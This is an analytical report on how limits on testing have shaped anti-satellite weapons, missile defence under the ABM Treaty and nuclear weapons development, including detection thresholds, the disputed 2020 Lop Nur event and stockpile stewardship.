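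The Aviationist's *Celestial Eagle Flight* (2025) reports that the Air Force planned to buy 112 operational missiles and modify 20 F-15s to carry them. Contractors built 15 missiles. The Air Force flew five, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Flying Tomato Can* (2009).

| Flight | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| January 1984 | None (no homing vehicle on board) | Success |
| November 1984 | A star | Partial success |
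| September 1985 | Solwind satellite | Satellite destroyed |
| Two flights after the Solwind test | Stars | No collision possible |

Congress started restricting tests of the Air Force's anti-satellite missile before the missile first flew. For the 1984 fiscal year, it blocked money for tests against objects in space unless the president certified that he was seeking a ban in good faith and that the tests were necessary for national security. For 1985, it allowed at most three such tests, after 15 days' notice, and the Air Force carried out only one.

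On 13 September 1985 Major Wilbert Pearson launched a missile that hit Solwind, an American research satellite, 555 kilometres above the Pacific. The notice rule had delayed the shot by nine days. Solwind had completed its main work, but Navy physicists were still using it and found the next day that their data had stopped. The collision produced more than 250 trackable pieces of debris, the last of which stayed in orbit until 2002.

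In December 1985 Congress banned further tests of the missile against satellites. The Air Force had put two target satellites into orbit for the next tests the day before. Supporters of the ban feared that more tests would start a race in another kind of strategic weapon. The ban still allowed test flights, so the Air Force aimed the missile at stars. A star gave the infrared sensor something to follow, but these flights couldn't show whether the homing vehicle would hit a satellite.

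Congress renewed the ban in 1986. In November 1987, Congress and the White House agreed to extend it again, with a provision for suspending it if the Soviet Union resumed testing. The Pentagon cancelled the missile in 1988.

### Why the American programme ended

By 1986 the estimated cost had risen from $500 million to more than $5 billion, or about $45 million per planned missile. The ban was then at most a year old, so it can explain only a small part of the increase. An Air Force-sponsored assessment attributed the cancellation to problems with the homing guidance and to testing delays, and said both had raised the cost. Congress's restrictions probably caused some of these delays, so cost and the test ban were not entirely separate causes of the cancellation.

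Military demand also seems to have been limited. The missile could reach only about 560 kilometres, and many important satellites orbit far higher. White Eagle Aerospace's *Historic ASAT Test*, an article on a company website, lists tepid Air Force support among the reasons for cancellation, alongside cost and concern about treaties. The article is weak evidence of the Air Force's private views, but the service's behaviour in 1988 is consistent with its account. After Congress voted that April not to extend the ban, the Air Force did not revive the missile and instead began planning other ASATs, in particular a ground-based laser.

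The ban therefore probably ended a programme that was already in trouble. It mattered mainly because commanders will not trust a weapon that destroys its target by collision until it has done so at least a few times, and Congress stopped the tests after one collision. The Air Force would have had good reason to store the missiles it had built and resume testing in 1988 if they had been cheap and it had wanted them badly.

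### Soviet work during the moratorium

The Soviet Union observed its moratorium on ASAT tests but continued ASAT research. Its co-orbital weapon stayed in service until Russia retired it in 1993. Soviet engineers reportedly also worked on a missile for the MiG-31 fighter, similar to the American one, though the Union of Concerned Scientists finds no evidence that anyone pursued it seriously. American intelligence agencies reported that the Soviet Union had a laser that could threaten satellites, and the US military cited this as a reason for its own research.

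The most ambitious project was a space "battle station" intended to attack American missile defences in orbit. In 1987 Soviet engineers launched what was reportedly an unarmed test platform for it, but the platform failed to reach orbit and fell into the Pacific. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had learned of the project only shortly before the launch, and he refused to fund it further.

Work continued on a new co-orbital system called Naryad. According to Secure World Foundation's *Russian Co-orbital Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024), it was to reach a much wider range of orbits and launch large numbers of interceptors quickly. Its rocket made two suborbital flights in 1990 and 1991. Soviet designers could thus develop a successor to their old weapon without firing at a satellite, although they could not yet test the whole system.

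The United States used a similar loophole in September 1986. The ban Congress then had in force covered only tests of the F-15 missile against satellites, so SDI scientists were able to carry out an interception in orbit called Delta 180, which was officially a missile-defence experiment. Secure World Foundation's *US Co-orbital Anti-Satellite Testing* classes it as the only American test of a co-orbital interception.

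### What the ABM Treaty let engineers test

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear threats, the treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty's limits on types of defence were much stricter. Under Article V, neither side could "develop, test, or deploy" defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Engineers could develop and test fixed, land-based systems at agreed test ranges, with no more than 15 launchers in total.

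The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed research. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development applied once a prototype left the laboratory for field testing. The two sides could observe many of each other's field tests but had no way to watch each other's laboratories.

Article VI barred both sides from giving missiles, launchers or radars built for other purposes the ability to stop strategic missiles, and from testing them "in an ABM mode". Without it, a state could have developed a powerful anti-aircraft missile, tested it against targets that flew like intercontinental missiles, and deployed it across the country as air defence. The American delegation said that an interceptor would count as tested in an ABM mode if, for example, it flew against a target that followed the flight path of a strategic missile. A weapon's status under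 the article therefore depended partly on how its owner had tested it, much as warhead counts under SALT II later depended on flight tests.

Anti-satellite weapons fell under the treaty only if they could also stop strategic missiles. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the treaty gave no clear way to infer whether a weapon could do this. A state could test a homing vehicle against satellites for years and maintain that it was useless against missiles.

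### The dispute over SDI tests

SDI depended heavily on proposed space weapons, and Article V appeared to forbid testing them. But in a statement attached to the treaty, the two countries had agreed to discuss specific limits on future defences "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. In October 1985 the Reagan administration adopted what became known as the broad reading. It argued that this statement, not Article V, governed the new technologies, so the United States could develop and test them even in space and needed Soviet agreement only to deploy them.

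Supporters of the narrow reading replied that Article V banned development and testing of all space-based defences, whatever their technology. They held that the attached statement covered only new kinds of fixed, land-based defence. In *Removing the ABM Treaty Obstacle to U.S. and Soviet Defenses Against Missiles*, a paper in favour of SDI, Spring (1991) describes the Soviet position as stricter still, allowing no tests in space even for research.

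The administration said the broad reading was legally correct but that it would keep SDI within the narrow reading for the time being. From 1987, Congress withheld money for tests that went beyond the narrow reading. The two governments reached a compromise on SDI at a summit that December. According to Spring, Moscow accepted some tests in space as part of it. The governments then disagreed for 18 months about what the compromise meant.

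The programme mainly produced ground-based systems, as one would expect if the treaty had redirected SDI towards the defences it could test freely. But space-based defence was also extremely expensive, because interceptors in low orbits keep moving away from the missiles they are supposed to stop, which means that many are needed. Spring wanted up to 1,000 to protect against a limited attack. Even without the treaty, Congress might not have paid for so many.

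The 1963 test ban was a second obstacle to the X-ray laser because it prohibited setting off the weapon's nuclear power source in space. Designers therefore could not legally test the complete weapon where it was meant to work, but the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that they could still explode the power source underground and test the other parts separately in orbit.

### Tests after the American withdrawal in 2002

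The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was restricting American tests in its last year. In July 2001 a Pentagon review group found that several plans could violate it, including building a test site in Alaska, using ships' radars to track long-range targets, and using missile-defence radars together with other radars in one test. Officials said they would postpone or change such tests if they could not agree on amendments with Russia. That December President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the treaty, partly so that it could test freely. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

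The United States then pursued three kinds of defence. It installed ground-based interceptors in Alaska from 2004. It also developed the ship-launched SM-3, which destroyed a mock intercontinental missile near Hawaii in November 2020, in a test that Article V would have prohibited. A laser carried on a large aircraft shot down a ballistic missile in 2010, but the Pentagon soon gave it up as impractical. The treaty had therefore held back sea-based defence more than it had the airborne laser.

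Space-based interceptors made little visible progress for about two decades after the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, though no treaty prohibited them. This suggests that cost and technical difficulty had restrained their development at least as much as Article V had.

### One interceptor, two targets

The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* explains why a missile-defence interceptor is also a potential ASAT. Both need a rocket, guidance and a vehicle that can collide with a target. The interceptor also has to reach the satellite's altitude, and a simple calculation gives a rough idea of whether it can. If a missile reaches speed v and gravity is g, then, ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth,

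greatest range = v² ÷ g

greatest height = v² ÷ 2g

An interceptor fired straight up can lift its payload to a height of half its maximum range, so one with a range of 2,000 kilometres can reach about 1,000 kilometres. That is high enough to reach many reconnaissance satellites but far below the early-warning satellites at about 36,000 kilometres.

Satellites are usually easier to hit than long-range missiles. A satellite follows a predictable path, while a missile may arrive at any time, surrounded by decoys. A military that can intercept long-range missiles can therefore be fairly confident of hitting a satellite in low orbit, but hitting a satellite is much weaker evidence that it can intercept missiles.

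In February 2008 the US Navy showed that a missile-defence weapon could also destroy a satellite when it used an SM-3 interceptor against a failed American reconnaissance satellite. The United States had no anti-satellite (ASAT) programme like that of the 1980s, so a ban on testing dedicated ASATs would not have prevented the Navy from acquiring this ability.

### Destructive tests and the pledge of 2022

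China had destroyed one of its own satellites a year earlier, in the first such test since Solwind. India and Russia later destroyed satellites of their own. All the tests in the table used direct-ascent weapons, which fly straight to the target without first entering orbit.

| Date | Country | Weapon | Altitude | Trackable debris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1985 | United States | F-15 missile | 555 km | More than 250 pieces |
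| January 2007 | China | SC-19 | 865 km | More than 3,500 |
| February 2008 | United States | SM-3 | About 250 km | About 175 |
| March 2019 | India | Missile-defence interceptor | About 280 km | About 130 |
| November 2021 | Russia | Probably Nudol | About 480 km | More than 1,500 |

Debris from a low-altitude test soon falls into the atmosphere, but debris from a higher one can stay in orbit for decades. Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* reports that more than 2,500 pieces from the Chinese test were still in orbit after 18 years. The foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from all American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

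In April 2022, five months after the Russian test, the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent ASAT missiles. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) notes that the United States was the first country to do so and that no international law prohibited such tests. That December the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same promise. SpaceNews (2023) gives the vote as 155 in favour and nine against, with nine abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained.

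By 2025, 37 other countries had joined the American pledge, far fewer than had voted for the resolution. Of the four countries that have destroyed a satellite with a missile, only the United States has joined. Most of the other countries that joined had no means of carrying out such a test, so their promises don't directly restrain any weapons programme, though they may strengthen a general expectation that nobody should create debris.

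The United States may not have given up much through its restraint either. The Federation of American Scientists argues that Washington would almost certainly not have made the pledge if it had doubted its ability to disrupt enemy satellites in a war. It could already check its interceptors with simulations and missile-defence tests. China and Russia can do the same, and the Federation concludes that destructive tests have little military value for anyone. This is a good argument for a ban, since states would lose so little, but it also means that a ban would barely slow ASAT development. Secure World Foundation mentions reports that China may already have a new direct-ascent interceptor, although its last destructive test was in 2007.

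### What the pledge leaves out

The pledge covers only one way of testing one kind of weapon. A state that makes it may still build and deploy direct-ascent missiles, and may test them by sending them past a satellite or aiming them at an empty point in space. The Air Force tests that aimed missiles at stars during Congress's ban would have complied, as would missile-defence tests against targets that never enter orbit.

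Co-orbital weapons are outside the pledge even if they destroy their target. This omission matters more as satellites get better at manoeuvring close to one another. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) reports that France, Germany, India and Japan have started or shown interest in programmes for "bodyguard" satellites, which could also approach and attack enemy satellites. An inspection or refuelling mission can provide practice for such an attack, so a ban on co-orbital tests would be much harder to define than one on explosions or collisions.

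The pledge also does not cover lasers, jamming (drowning out a satellite's signals) or computer attacks. Samson and Brett found that only non-destructive methods such as these have been used in actual conflicts. They cite a count of 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the Russia-Ukraine war between February 2022 and March 2025. These weapons have advantages of their own, so the pledge did not necessarily cause armed forces to turn to them. A jammer leaves no debris, its effects can be temporary, and its owner may be able to deny responsibility.

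At UN talks in July 2026, some governments still wanted a binding ban on destructive tests. Others objected that a rule about testing was too narrow because it did not cover deployment, use or weapons based in space. The Federation of American Scientists suggests extending the pledge to all tests that create debris, including co-orbital ones, and perhaps later combining it with limits on interceptors. Such limits would restrain development far more, but would also revive the conflict with missile defence that ended the ABM Treaty.

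### Weapons in orbit, 2025–26

American policy has moved the other way. In early 2025 President Trump ordered a missile-defence system, now called Golden Dome, with a layer of interceptors in space (Raju, *Space security governance*, 2026). The government has since awarded at least one contract for prototypes. In September 2026 the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, announced that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons", without saying what they were. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) calls this the first official American acknowledgement of weapons in space. The Outer Space Treaty does not prohibit conventional weapons in orbit.

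In late October 2026 China fired a projectile from a satellite. According to the Reuters report *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (AsiaOne, 2026), China was trying to intercept a missile launched from Earth. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, said China had launched a surface-to-air missile at the same time to disguise the test. Altman (2026) points out in *New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor Test From America’s Top Commander* that this leaves unclear whether the missile was a target or only a distraction. Nobody outside China has established whether the interception worked.

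*Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes two of Reuters' sources as saying that the test did not create a dangerous debris field. China has not made the 2022 pledge, but the test would have been consistent with it, because the weapon was already in orbit and did not destroy a satellite. Article V of the ABM Treaty would have prohibited an American or Russian test of the same kind.

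Meink said in December that the United States and its allies had long restricted their own space weapons in the hope that others would do the same. He now considers that policy irresponsible because China has been testing for decades. He also confirmed that the United States has tested weapons in space. The pledge on destructive missile tests remains in effect, and no country has openly carried out such a test since Russia in 2021.

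## Which tests can be detected

Test limits appeal to negotiators because outsiders can usually detect a test, though some tests are much easier to detect than others. Seismometers in other countries can pick up a warhead explosion, but outsiders can't observe a warhead design on a laboratory computer.

| Event | What outsiders may observe | What may stay unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Underground nuclear explosion | Seismic waves, sometimes leaking radioactive gas | Whether a small tremor was nuclear |
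| Missile flight | The rocket's heat, its track on radar, its radio signals | The payload, or whether it was a space launch |
| Destruction of a satellite | Debris that radars can track, sometimes for years | Whether the interceptor was meant for satellites or missiles |
| Software trial | Almost nothing outside the building | Whether it took place at all |

A government can simulate a warhead or run a new guidance program thousands of times on its computers without outsiders knowing. They might work out that a computer centre uses a lot of electricity, but not what it is calculating. Inspectors would need access to the computers or their records to check a limit on such trials.

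### The monitoring network and its threshold

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna runs a worldwide monitoring network. According to CTBTO (2026), 307 of the planned 337 facilities were operating in February. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-pitched sound in the air. Radionuclide stations detect radioactive particles and gases, which are the best proof that an explosion was nuclear.

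The network can currently identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, notes that this is better than the network's original goal of 1,000 tonnes.

The detection threshold varies by location. Many stations use an array of sensors instead of one, because adding their recordings strengthens the signal relative to the noise. In theory, sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of sensors, so 16 sensors would make a station four times as sensitive as one. Analysts can also compare a faint signal with recordings of earlier events at the same place. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2020 estimate by two experts at the Livermore laboratory that this method might reveal explosions of a few tons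 or less at known test sites.

Analysts then have to decide what caused the signal. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions and mainly produces compressional waves, while an earthquake usually produces stronger shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) examines a magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. The event's waves looked more like those of past earthquakes in the region than those of past nuclear tests.

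### Muffled explosions

A state can try to hide a test by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground chamber instead of in close contact with the rock. Less of the shock reaches distant seismometers. Liang reports the National Research Council's 2012 estimate that decoupling in rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. But the council warned that a state could not be sure how much the chamber would muffle the blast, and radioactive gas may still escape.

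On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve detection of decoupled nuclear tests. Researchers recorded the explosion with seismometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, and other instruments. They also released radioactive tracers and sampled for them. The data will help them check their models and refine the algorithms that analyse suspicious signals.

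### The alleged test of June 2020

US reports have said since 2019 that China and Russia were probably conducting secret low-yield tests. President Trump cited other countries' testing programmes in his order of October 2025. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered missile and an underwater drone. Both are delivery systems, so Trump may not have been referring to the alleged explosions.

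Thomas DiNanno, the US under-secretary of state for arms control, made the first detailed public accusation on 6 February 2026. He told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a decoupled nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons.

Eleven days later his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event there. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as seeing very little possibility that it was "anything but an explosion, a singular explosion". The ten known tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). Each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much ground motion, so even the weakest of these tests shook the ground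 about 140 times as strongly as the 2020 event.

CTBTO reported two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and said its data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. Its published coordinates for them are about 60 kilometres apart, although such weak events are hard to locate accurately. SWP suggests that the second signal came from the test chamber collapsing. If so, both signals came from the same place, and the published coordinates are far off.

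SWP also reports a US estimate that the event was equivalent to 10 tons of TNT, but the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* says that American officials did not specify a yield. SWP multiplies the 10 tons by 20 to 40 to allow for decoupling, which muffles the signal from an explosion, and gets 200 to 400 tons. It argues that an explosion of that size is too powerful for a permitted experiment with chemical explosives and was therefore probably nuclear. But the multiplication is justified only if someone muffled the explosion, which is part of what the argument is meant to prove. Ten tons of ordinary explosive in close contact with the rock could have produced a similar signal.

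Independent seismologists have not established whether the allegation is true. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the time of the alleged test, with the strong compressional waves expected of an explosion. It cautioned that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

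Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's data for small events that its routine analysis had missed. He compared the recordings with those of 76 earlier events in the area and found 30 small events over three days. Twenty fell between 6:00 and 15:00, which suggested to him that most came from open-pit mining and other industry. Kitov did not know the alleged time of the test, so he did not examine that event specifically. But his search shows that small unexplained signals are not unusual in this region. The alleged test, at 9:18 GMT, also falls within the hours when mining was most active.

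China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. Its ambassador in Vienna cited the CTBTO's statements in China's defence, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish institute PISM, noted on 17 February that no other government had confirmed the test. Russia also denies testing, and the public accusations against it are less specific.

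SWP calls the evidence inconclusive but thinks governments should take the allegation seriously, because Beijing has offered no convincing alternative explanation. China and Russia also declined the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to the American test site. The CTBT allows inspections that might resolve such disputes, but only once it enters into force.

### How measurement helped settle an earlier dispute

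The Reagan administration's charge that Soviet tests exceeded the 150-kiloton limit helped delay the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Krepon writes in *The return of nuclear testing?* (Arms Control Wonk) that arguments over Soviet cheating stalled the treaty in the US Senate. According to SWP, the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out about 300 more tests before it entered into force.

Nobody doubted that the Soviet explosions were nuclear, so the dispute was only about their size. Seismologists estimated the yield Y from the magnitude m with a formula of the form

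m = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

The value of a depends on the rock. Rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock around Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, so an explosion of the same size registers a higher magnitude at Semipalatinsk. If b is 0.75 and an analyst uses a value of a that is 0.3 too low, the estimated yield will be 10^(0.3 ÷ 0.75), or about 2.5, times the true yield. A legal Soviet test of 100 kilotons would then look like an illegal test of 250 kilotons.

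In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. They placed a cable in the ground near the device. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the rate at which the cable shortened indicated the yield without relying on distant seismometers. Both sides could then compare this measurement with the seismic signals.

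The experiments supported seismologists who had argued that the US government was overestimating Soviet yields. They also showed that foreign teams could work at each other's most secret sites. In 1990 the two governments agreed on detailed rules for such measurements, and the treaty entered into force that December. Better measurement and greatly improved relations both contributed to the agreement.

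A similar exchange with China could help calibrate the signals from Lop Nur, but it would not show what happened there in 2020. The main question about that event is whether it was nuclear.

### What a state could learn from very small tests

Even a test with a yield of one kilogram of TNT would violate the CTBT's zero-yield rule, although that is only 1/500,000 of the network's detection threshold. The table compares the threshold for unmuffled tests with the uses that Liang and the National Research Council give for tests of different sizes.

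| Yield | Can the network identify it? | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 tons | Generally not | Safety tests and low-yield fission weapons |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | From about 500 tons | Improving some implosion designs and testing compact weapons |
| Several kilotons | Yes | New types of strategic warhead |

The explosions that are hardest to detect are therefore the least useful for developing new weapons. Supporters of the CTBT can argue that a country violating the treaty might hide a safety test, but probably not the tests it would need for a new strategic warhead. Decoupling weakens this argument because it could hide a test of several hundred tons, and perhaps a larger one.

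SWP argues that tests of a few hundred tons do matter for design, because China could use them to check its computer simulations, develop tactical warheads of less than a kiloton and make other warheads smaller. New data would be especially valuable to China because its earlier tests used fairly simple instruments. SWP's argument is convincing for tests of hundreds of tons but much less so for tests of a few kilograms, which would mainly help with safety and with checking calculations.

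### Inferring tiny yields from radiation

Seismometers are little help in detecting explosions of a few grams or kilograms, which take place inside an underground steel vessel. Inspectors could instead visit the vessel afterwards and measure the gamma rays from the debris. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this might work.

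When plutonium atoms split, they leave radioactive products that emit gamma rays of known energies. A larger yield leaves more of these products for each gram of plutonium, so inspectors can estimate the yield by comparing the products' gamma rays with those from the plutonium itself. But the result also depends on how much plutonium the experimenters used, how thick the vessel is and how long ago the test took place. The host might not reveal any of this.

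The researchers simulated 66 million gamma-ray measurements with different combinations of these unknowns. They calculated 82 ratios from each usable measurement and trained six kinds of machine-learning model on them. The most accurate method, XGBoost, combines many decision trees, each correcting errors left by earlier ones. For yields between one gram and 100 kilograms, its estimates were wrong by 12.4 per cent on average, even when the simulated inspectors arrived up to a year after the test.

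The model could also classify tests as above or below a given limit. With a limit of one kilogram, it was correct more than 95 per cent of the time for yields 100 grams above or below the limit. Most errors occurred close to the limit. With a limit of 10 kilograms, the model missed 2 per cent of 13-kilogram violations but wrongly flagged 13 per cent of legal 9-kilogram tests. Governments would probably want to allow a margin for error before accusing anyone of a violation.

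These results come entirely from simulations, and the models did poorly on cases outside the range of their training data. Inspectors would also need to put a detector about 20 centimetres from the vessel, so the method could not have resolved the dispute over Lop Nur without China's cooperation.

The method also measures yield, while the zero-yield rule turns on whether there was a self-sustaining chain reaction. The number of neutrons N changes over time according to

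dN/dt = α × N

If α rises above zero, even briefly, the reaction sustains itself and the test breaks the rule. The gamma rays show the total energy released, but they don't directly show whether α was ever positive. A yield above a few tens of grams is clear evidence of a violation, but a smaller yield can be ambiguous.

de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues therefore suggest that a yield limit might be easier to verify than the present rule. Before governments settled on zero yield, the United States had proposed a limit of 1.8 kilograms and Britain one of 45 kilograms. The researchers are fairly confident that a limit of about one gram would make tests useless for new designs by inexperienced states. They are unsure how much it would restrain established nuclear powers. A yield limit would also legalise some explosions that the CTBT now forbids.

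### A model of concealment against detection

AI could help states hide weapons work as well as detect it. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, modelled this contest for entire secret weapons programmes, not only tests. They gave a score P to technology that helps a state build a weapon in secret, and a score D to technology that helps others find out. The difference is

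relative advantage = P − D

In the model, P is 20 and D is 50 in 2025, so detection starts 30 points ahead. As P catches up, the chance of detection falls, though never below 10 per cent. The model assumes that states begin secret programmes at a rate of one every 20 years. In a second version, this rate can rise up to fourfold as concealment becomes easier.

The table gives the probability of at least one undetected programme within ten years. The modest improvements add 9 points to detection by the seventh year, and the large ones add 32 points by the sixth.

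| Initial doubling time of P | Modest improvements | Large improvements | Modest, with more attempts | Large, with more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

In the model, better detection works well if concealment technology improves slowly, but hardly helps when it improves fastest, unless better detection also reduces the number of attempts. Allison and Herzog conclude that in that case governments would need to restrict the technology itself or give states less reason to want nuclear weapons.

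The model's creators describe it as a way to structure the problem, not a forecast, and its results depend heavily on numbers they chose. For example, P can rise to 120, but even the large improvements bring D only to 82, so detection would necessarily fall behind if P grew quickly enough.

Allison and Herzog also point out that computer simulation can increasingly replace full-scale tests. If a state can develop a weapon without a test explosion, even a perfect seismic network will have nothing to detect.

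## Simulation as a substitute for nuclear tests

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992. Since then its laboratories have relied on stockpile stewardship, which combines inspections of stored warheads with laboratory experiments and computer simulation. Stewardship has made it easier to do without explosive tests. Critics object that it also lets weapon design continue, which the test ban was meant to discourage.

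The programme grew out of a meeting in Washington in May 1993. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who had studied the Livermore weapons laboratory since 1987, interviewed ten attendees and describes the meeting in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It*. President Clinton's energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, had asked the laboratory directors to explain why they needed the 15 tests that Congress had allowed. She had also invited three physicists who favoured a test ban, and the debate went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon, one director offered to keep the arsenal reliable without tests if the laboratories kept the resources they had while testing.

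### From old test records to a yearly judgement

Scientists at Livermore and Los Alamos check their simulation codes against records of more than 1,000 past tests. A National Academies letter to the government (2009) describes how they digitize old film, notebooks and instrument traces. They then simulate the old test with a modern code and calculate what the instruments should have recorded, including any distortion from the cables and sensors. A mismatch may come from an error in the code or a mistake made decades ago, and scientists have found both. Common Dreams' *Amid Renewed Nuclear Worries Dozens Classified Bomb Test Videos Made Public* (2017) reports that a Livermore team had scanned 4,200 of an estimated 10,000 test films. The team's leader, Greg Spriggs, wanted to leave future weapon physicists measurements for checking their codes.

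The codes calculate an explosion from equations for the behaviour of materials, radiation and nuclear reactions. Where scientists do not understand a process well enough, they use an adjustable number, or "knob", and set it so that the results match past tests. The laboratories had four such knobs in 2008, when a committee of the National Academies evaluated their methods. A chapter of *Use of the QMU Methodology*, the committee's report, calls them the largest gap in the scientific understanding of nuclear explosions.

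Experiments check parts of the calculation. In some, scientists use ordinary explosives to compress a harmless substitute for plutonium and take X-ray pictures of it. Others are subcritical experiments on plutonium itself. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser compresses pellets of fusion fuel so that scientists can study fusion and matter at extreme temperatures. In 2025 researchers also exposed plutonium samples there to intense bursts of neutrons to learn how missile defences might affect a warhead. None of these experiments reproduces a whole nuclear explosion.

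Inspectors also take warheads out of storage and examine them. According to the National Academy of Sciences, they picked 22 at random every two years from each type with 500 or more warheads. If a tenth of the warheads have a flaw that inspectors would recognise, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90

If only 2 per cent of the warheads have a flaw, the chance of detecting it falls to about 36 per cent, so a rare defect could go unnoticed for years. Engineers replace the nuclear parts of some of the inspected warheads with instruments and then flight-test these warheads.

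Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories write to the energy secretary about whether the arsenal is safe and reliable, and whether the country needs to resume testing in the following year.

### Margin and uncertainty

Since 2001 the laboratories have organised much of this evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). The National Academies' *Overview*, the first chapter of the 2008 evaluation, explains it with a simple ratio:

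confidence ratio = M ÷ U

The margin M is the difference between the performance designers expect and the minimum the weapon needs. The uncertainty U is the possible error in both figures.

Suppose a component needs 100 units of energy to work, give or take 5, and its designers supply 150, give or take 10. The margin is 50 and the uncertainty is 15, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 3.3. Even in the worst case, the component receives 140 units and needs 105. A ratio below one would mean that the component might fail.

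The laboratories aim for a ratio of about 3 or more because they may be underestimating the uncertainty. In 2008 they had not agreed whether U should mean one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) or two. A ratio of 3 by the first definition would be only 1.5 by the second, so officials could not safely compare figures from different laboratories.

The most difficult part of U to estimate is the error in the code itself. Imagine that three past tests used devices of size 1, 2 and 3, and that two formulas both predict the results perfectly:

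A: result = x

B: result = x + 0.1 × (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

For a device of size 2.5, formula A predicts 2.5 and formula B predicts about 2.46, so it hardly matters which is right. For a device of size 6, A predicts 6 and B predicts 12. The three tests cannot show which formula is correct, and neither can a faster computer, because it would calculate the same two predictions in less time.

Adding this kind of error to the earlier example shows how quickly confidence can disappear. The figures are hypothetical.

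| Design | Margin | Other uncertainty | Possible code error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a tested design | 50 | 15 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Slightly modified | 50 | 15 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Far from any test | 50 | 15 | 60 | 0.7 |

Designers can compensate by adding margin. If they supply 200 units instead of 150, the modified design's ratio rises to 5, but the unfamiliar design's reaches only 1.3. According to the National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program*, the B83, a heavy bomb, has higher ratios than American missile warheads, whose designers had to get the greatest yield from the least weight. The planners of the Reliable Replacement Warhead relaxed that requirement to gain margin. But increasing one margin can reduce another, since a change that makes a warhead more certain to work may make it less safe in an accident.

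The committee concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if its design was close enough to tested designs. It preferred a design between two successful tests to one beyond them. There was no accepted measure of "close enough", so the decision depended heavily on expert judgement.

Code error also creates a different risk from manufacturing faults. If one warhead in ten is faulty at random, a commander can assign two to a target and have a 99 per cent chance that at least one works. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a code error has made the whole design faulty, a second warhead of the same type does not help. A single nuclear test would reveal little about random faults but could largely settle whether the design works. This helps explain why armed forces want a new design tested even though, as the 2002 committee pointed out, the United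 States never ran enough tests for reliable statistics.

### The case against stewardship

Prager and Córdova Carrizales call stewardship a "test-ban work-around" that gives the United States the benefits of testing without the explosions. They count about 8,100 scientists and 13,200 engineers in the programme. Its research and technology budget rose from $2 billion in 2019 to $4.2 billion in the government's request for 2026.

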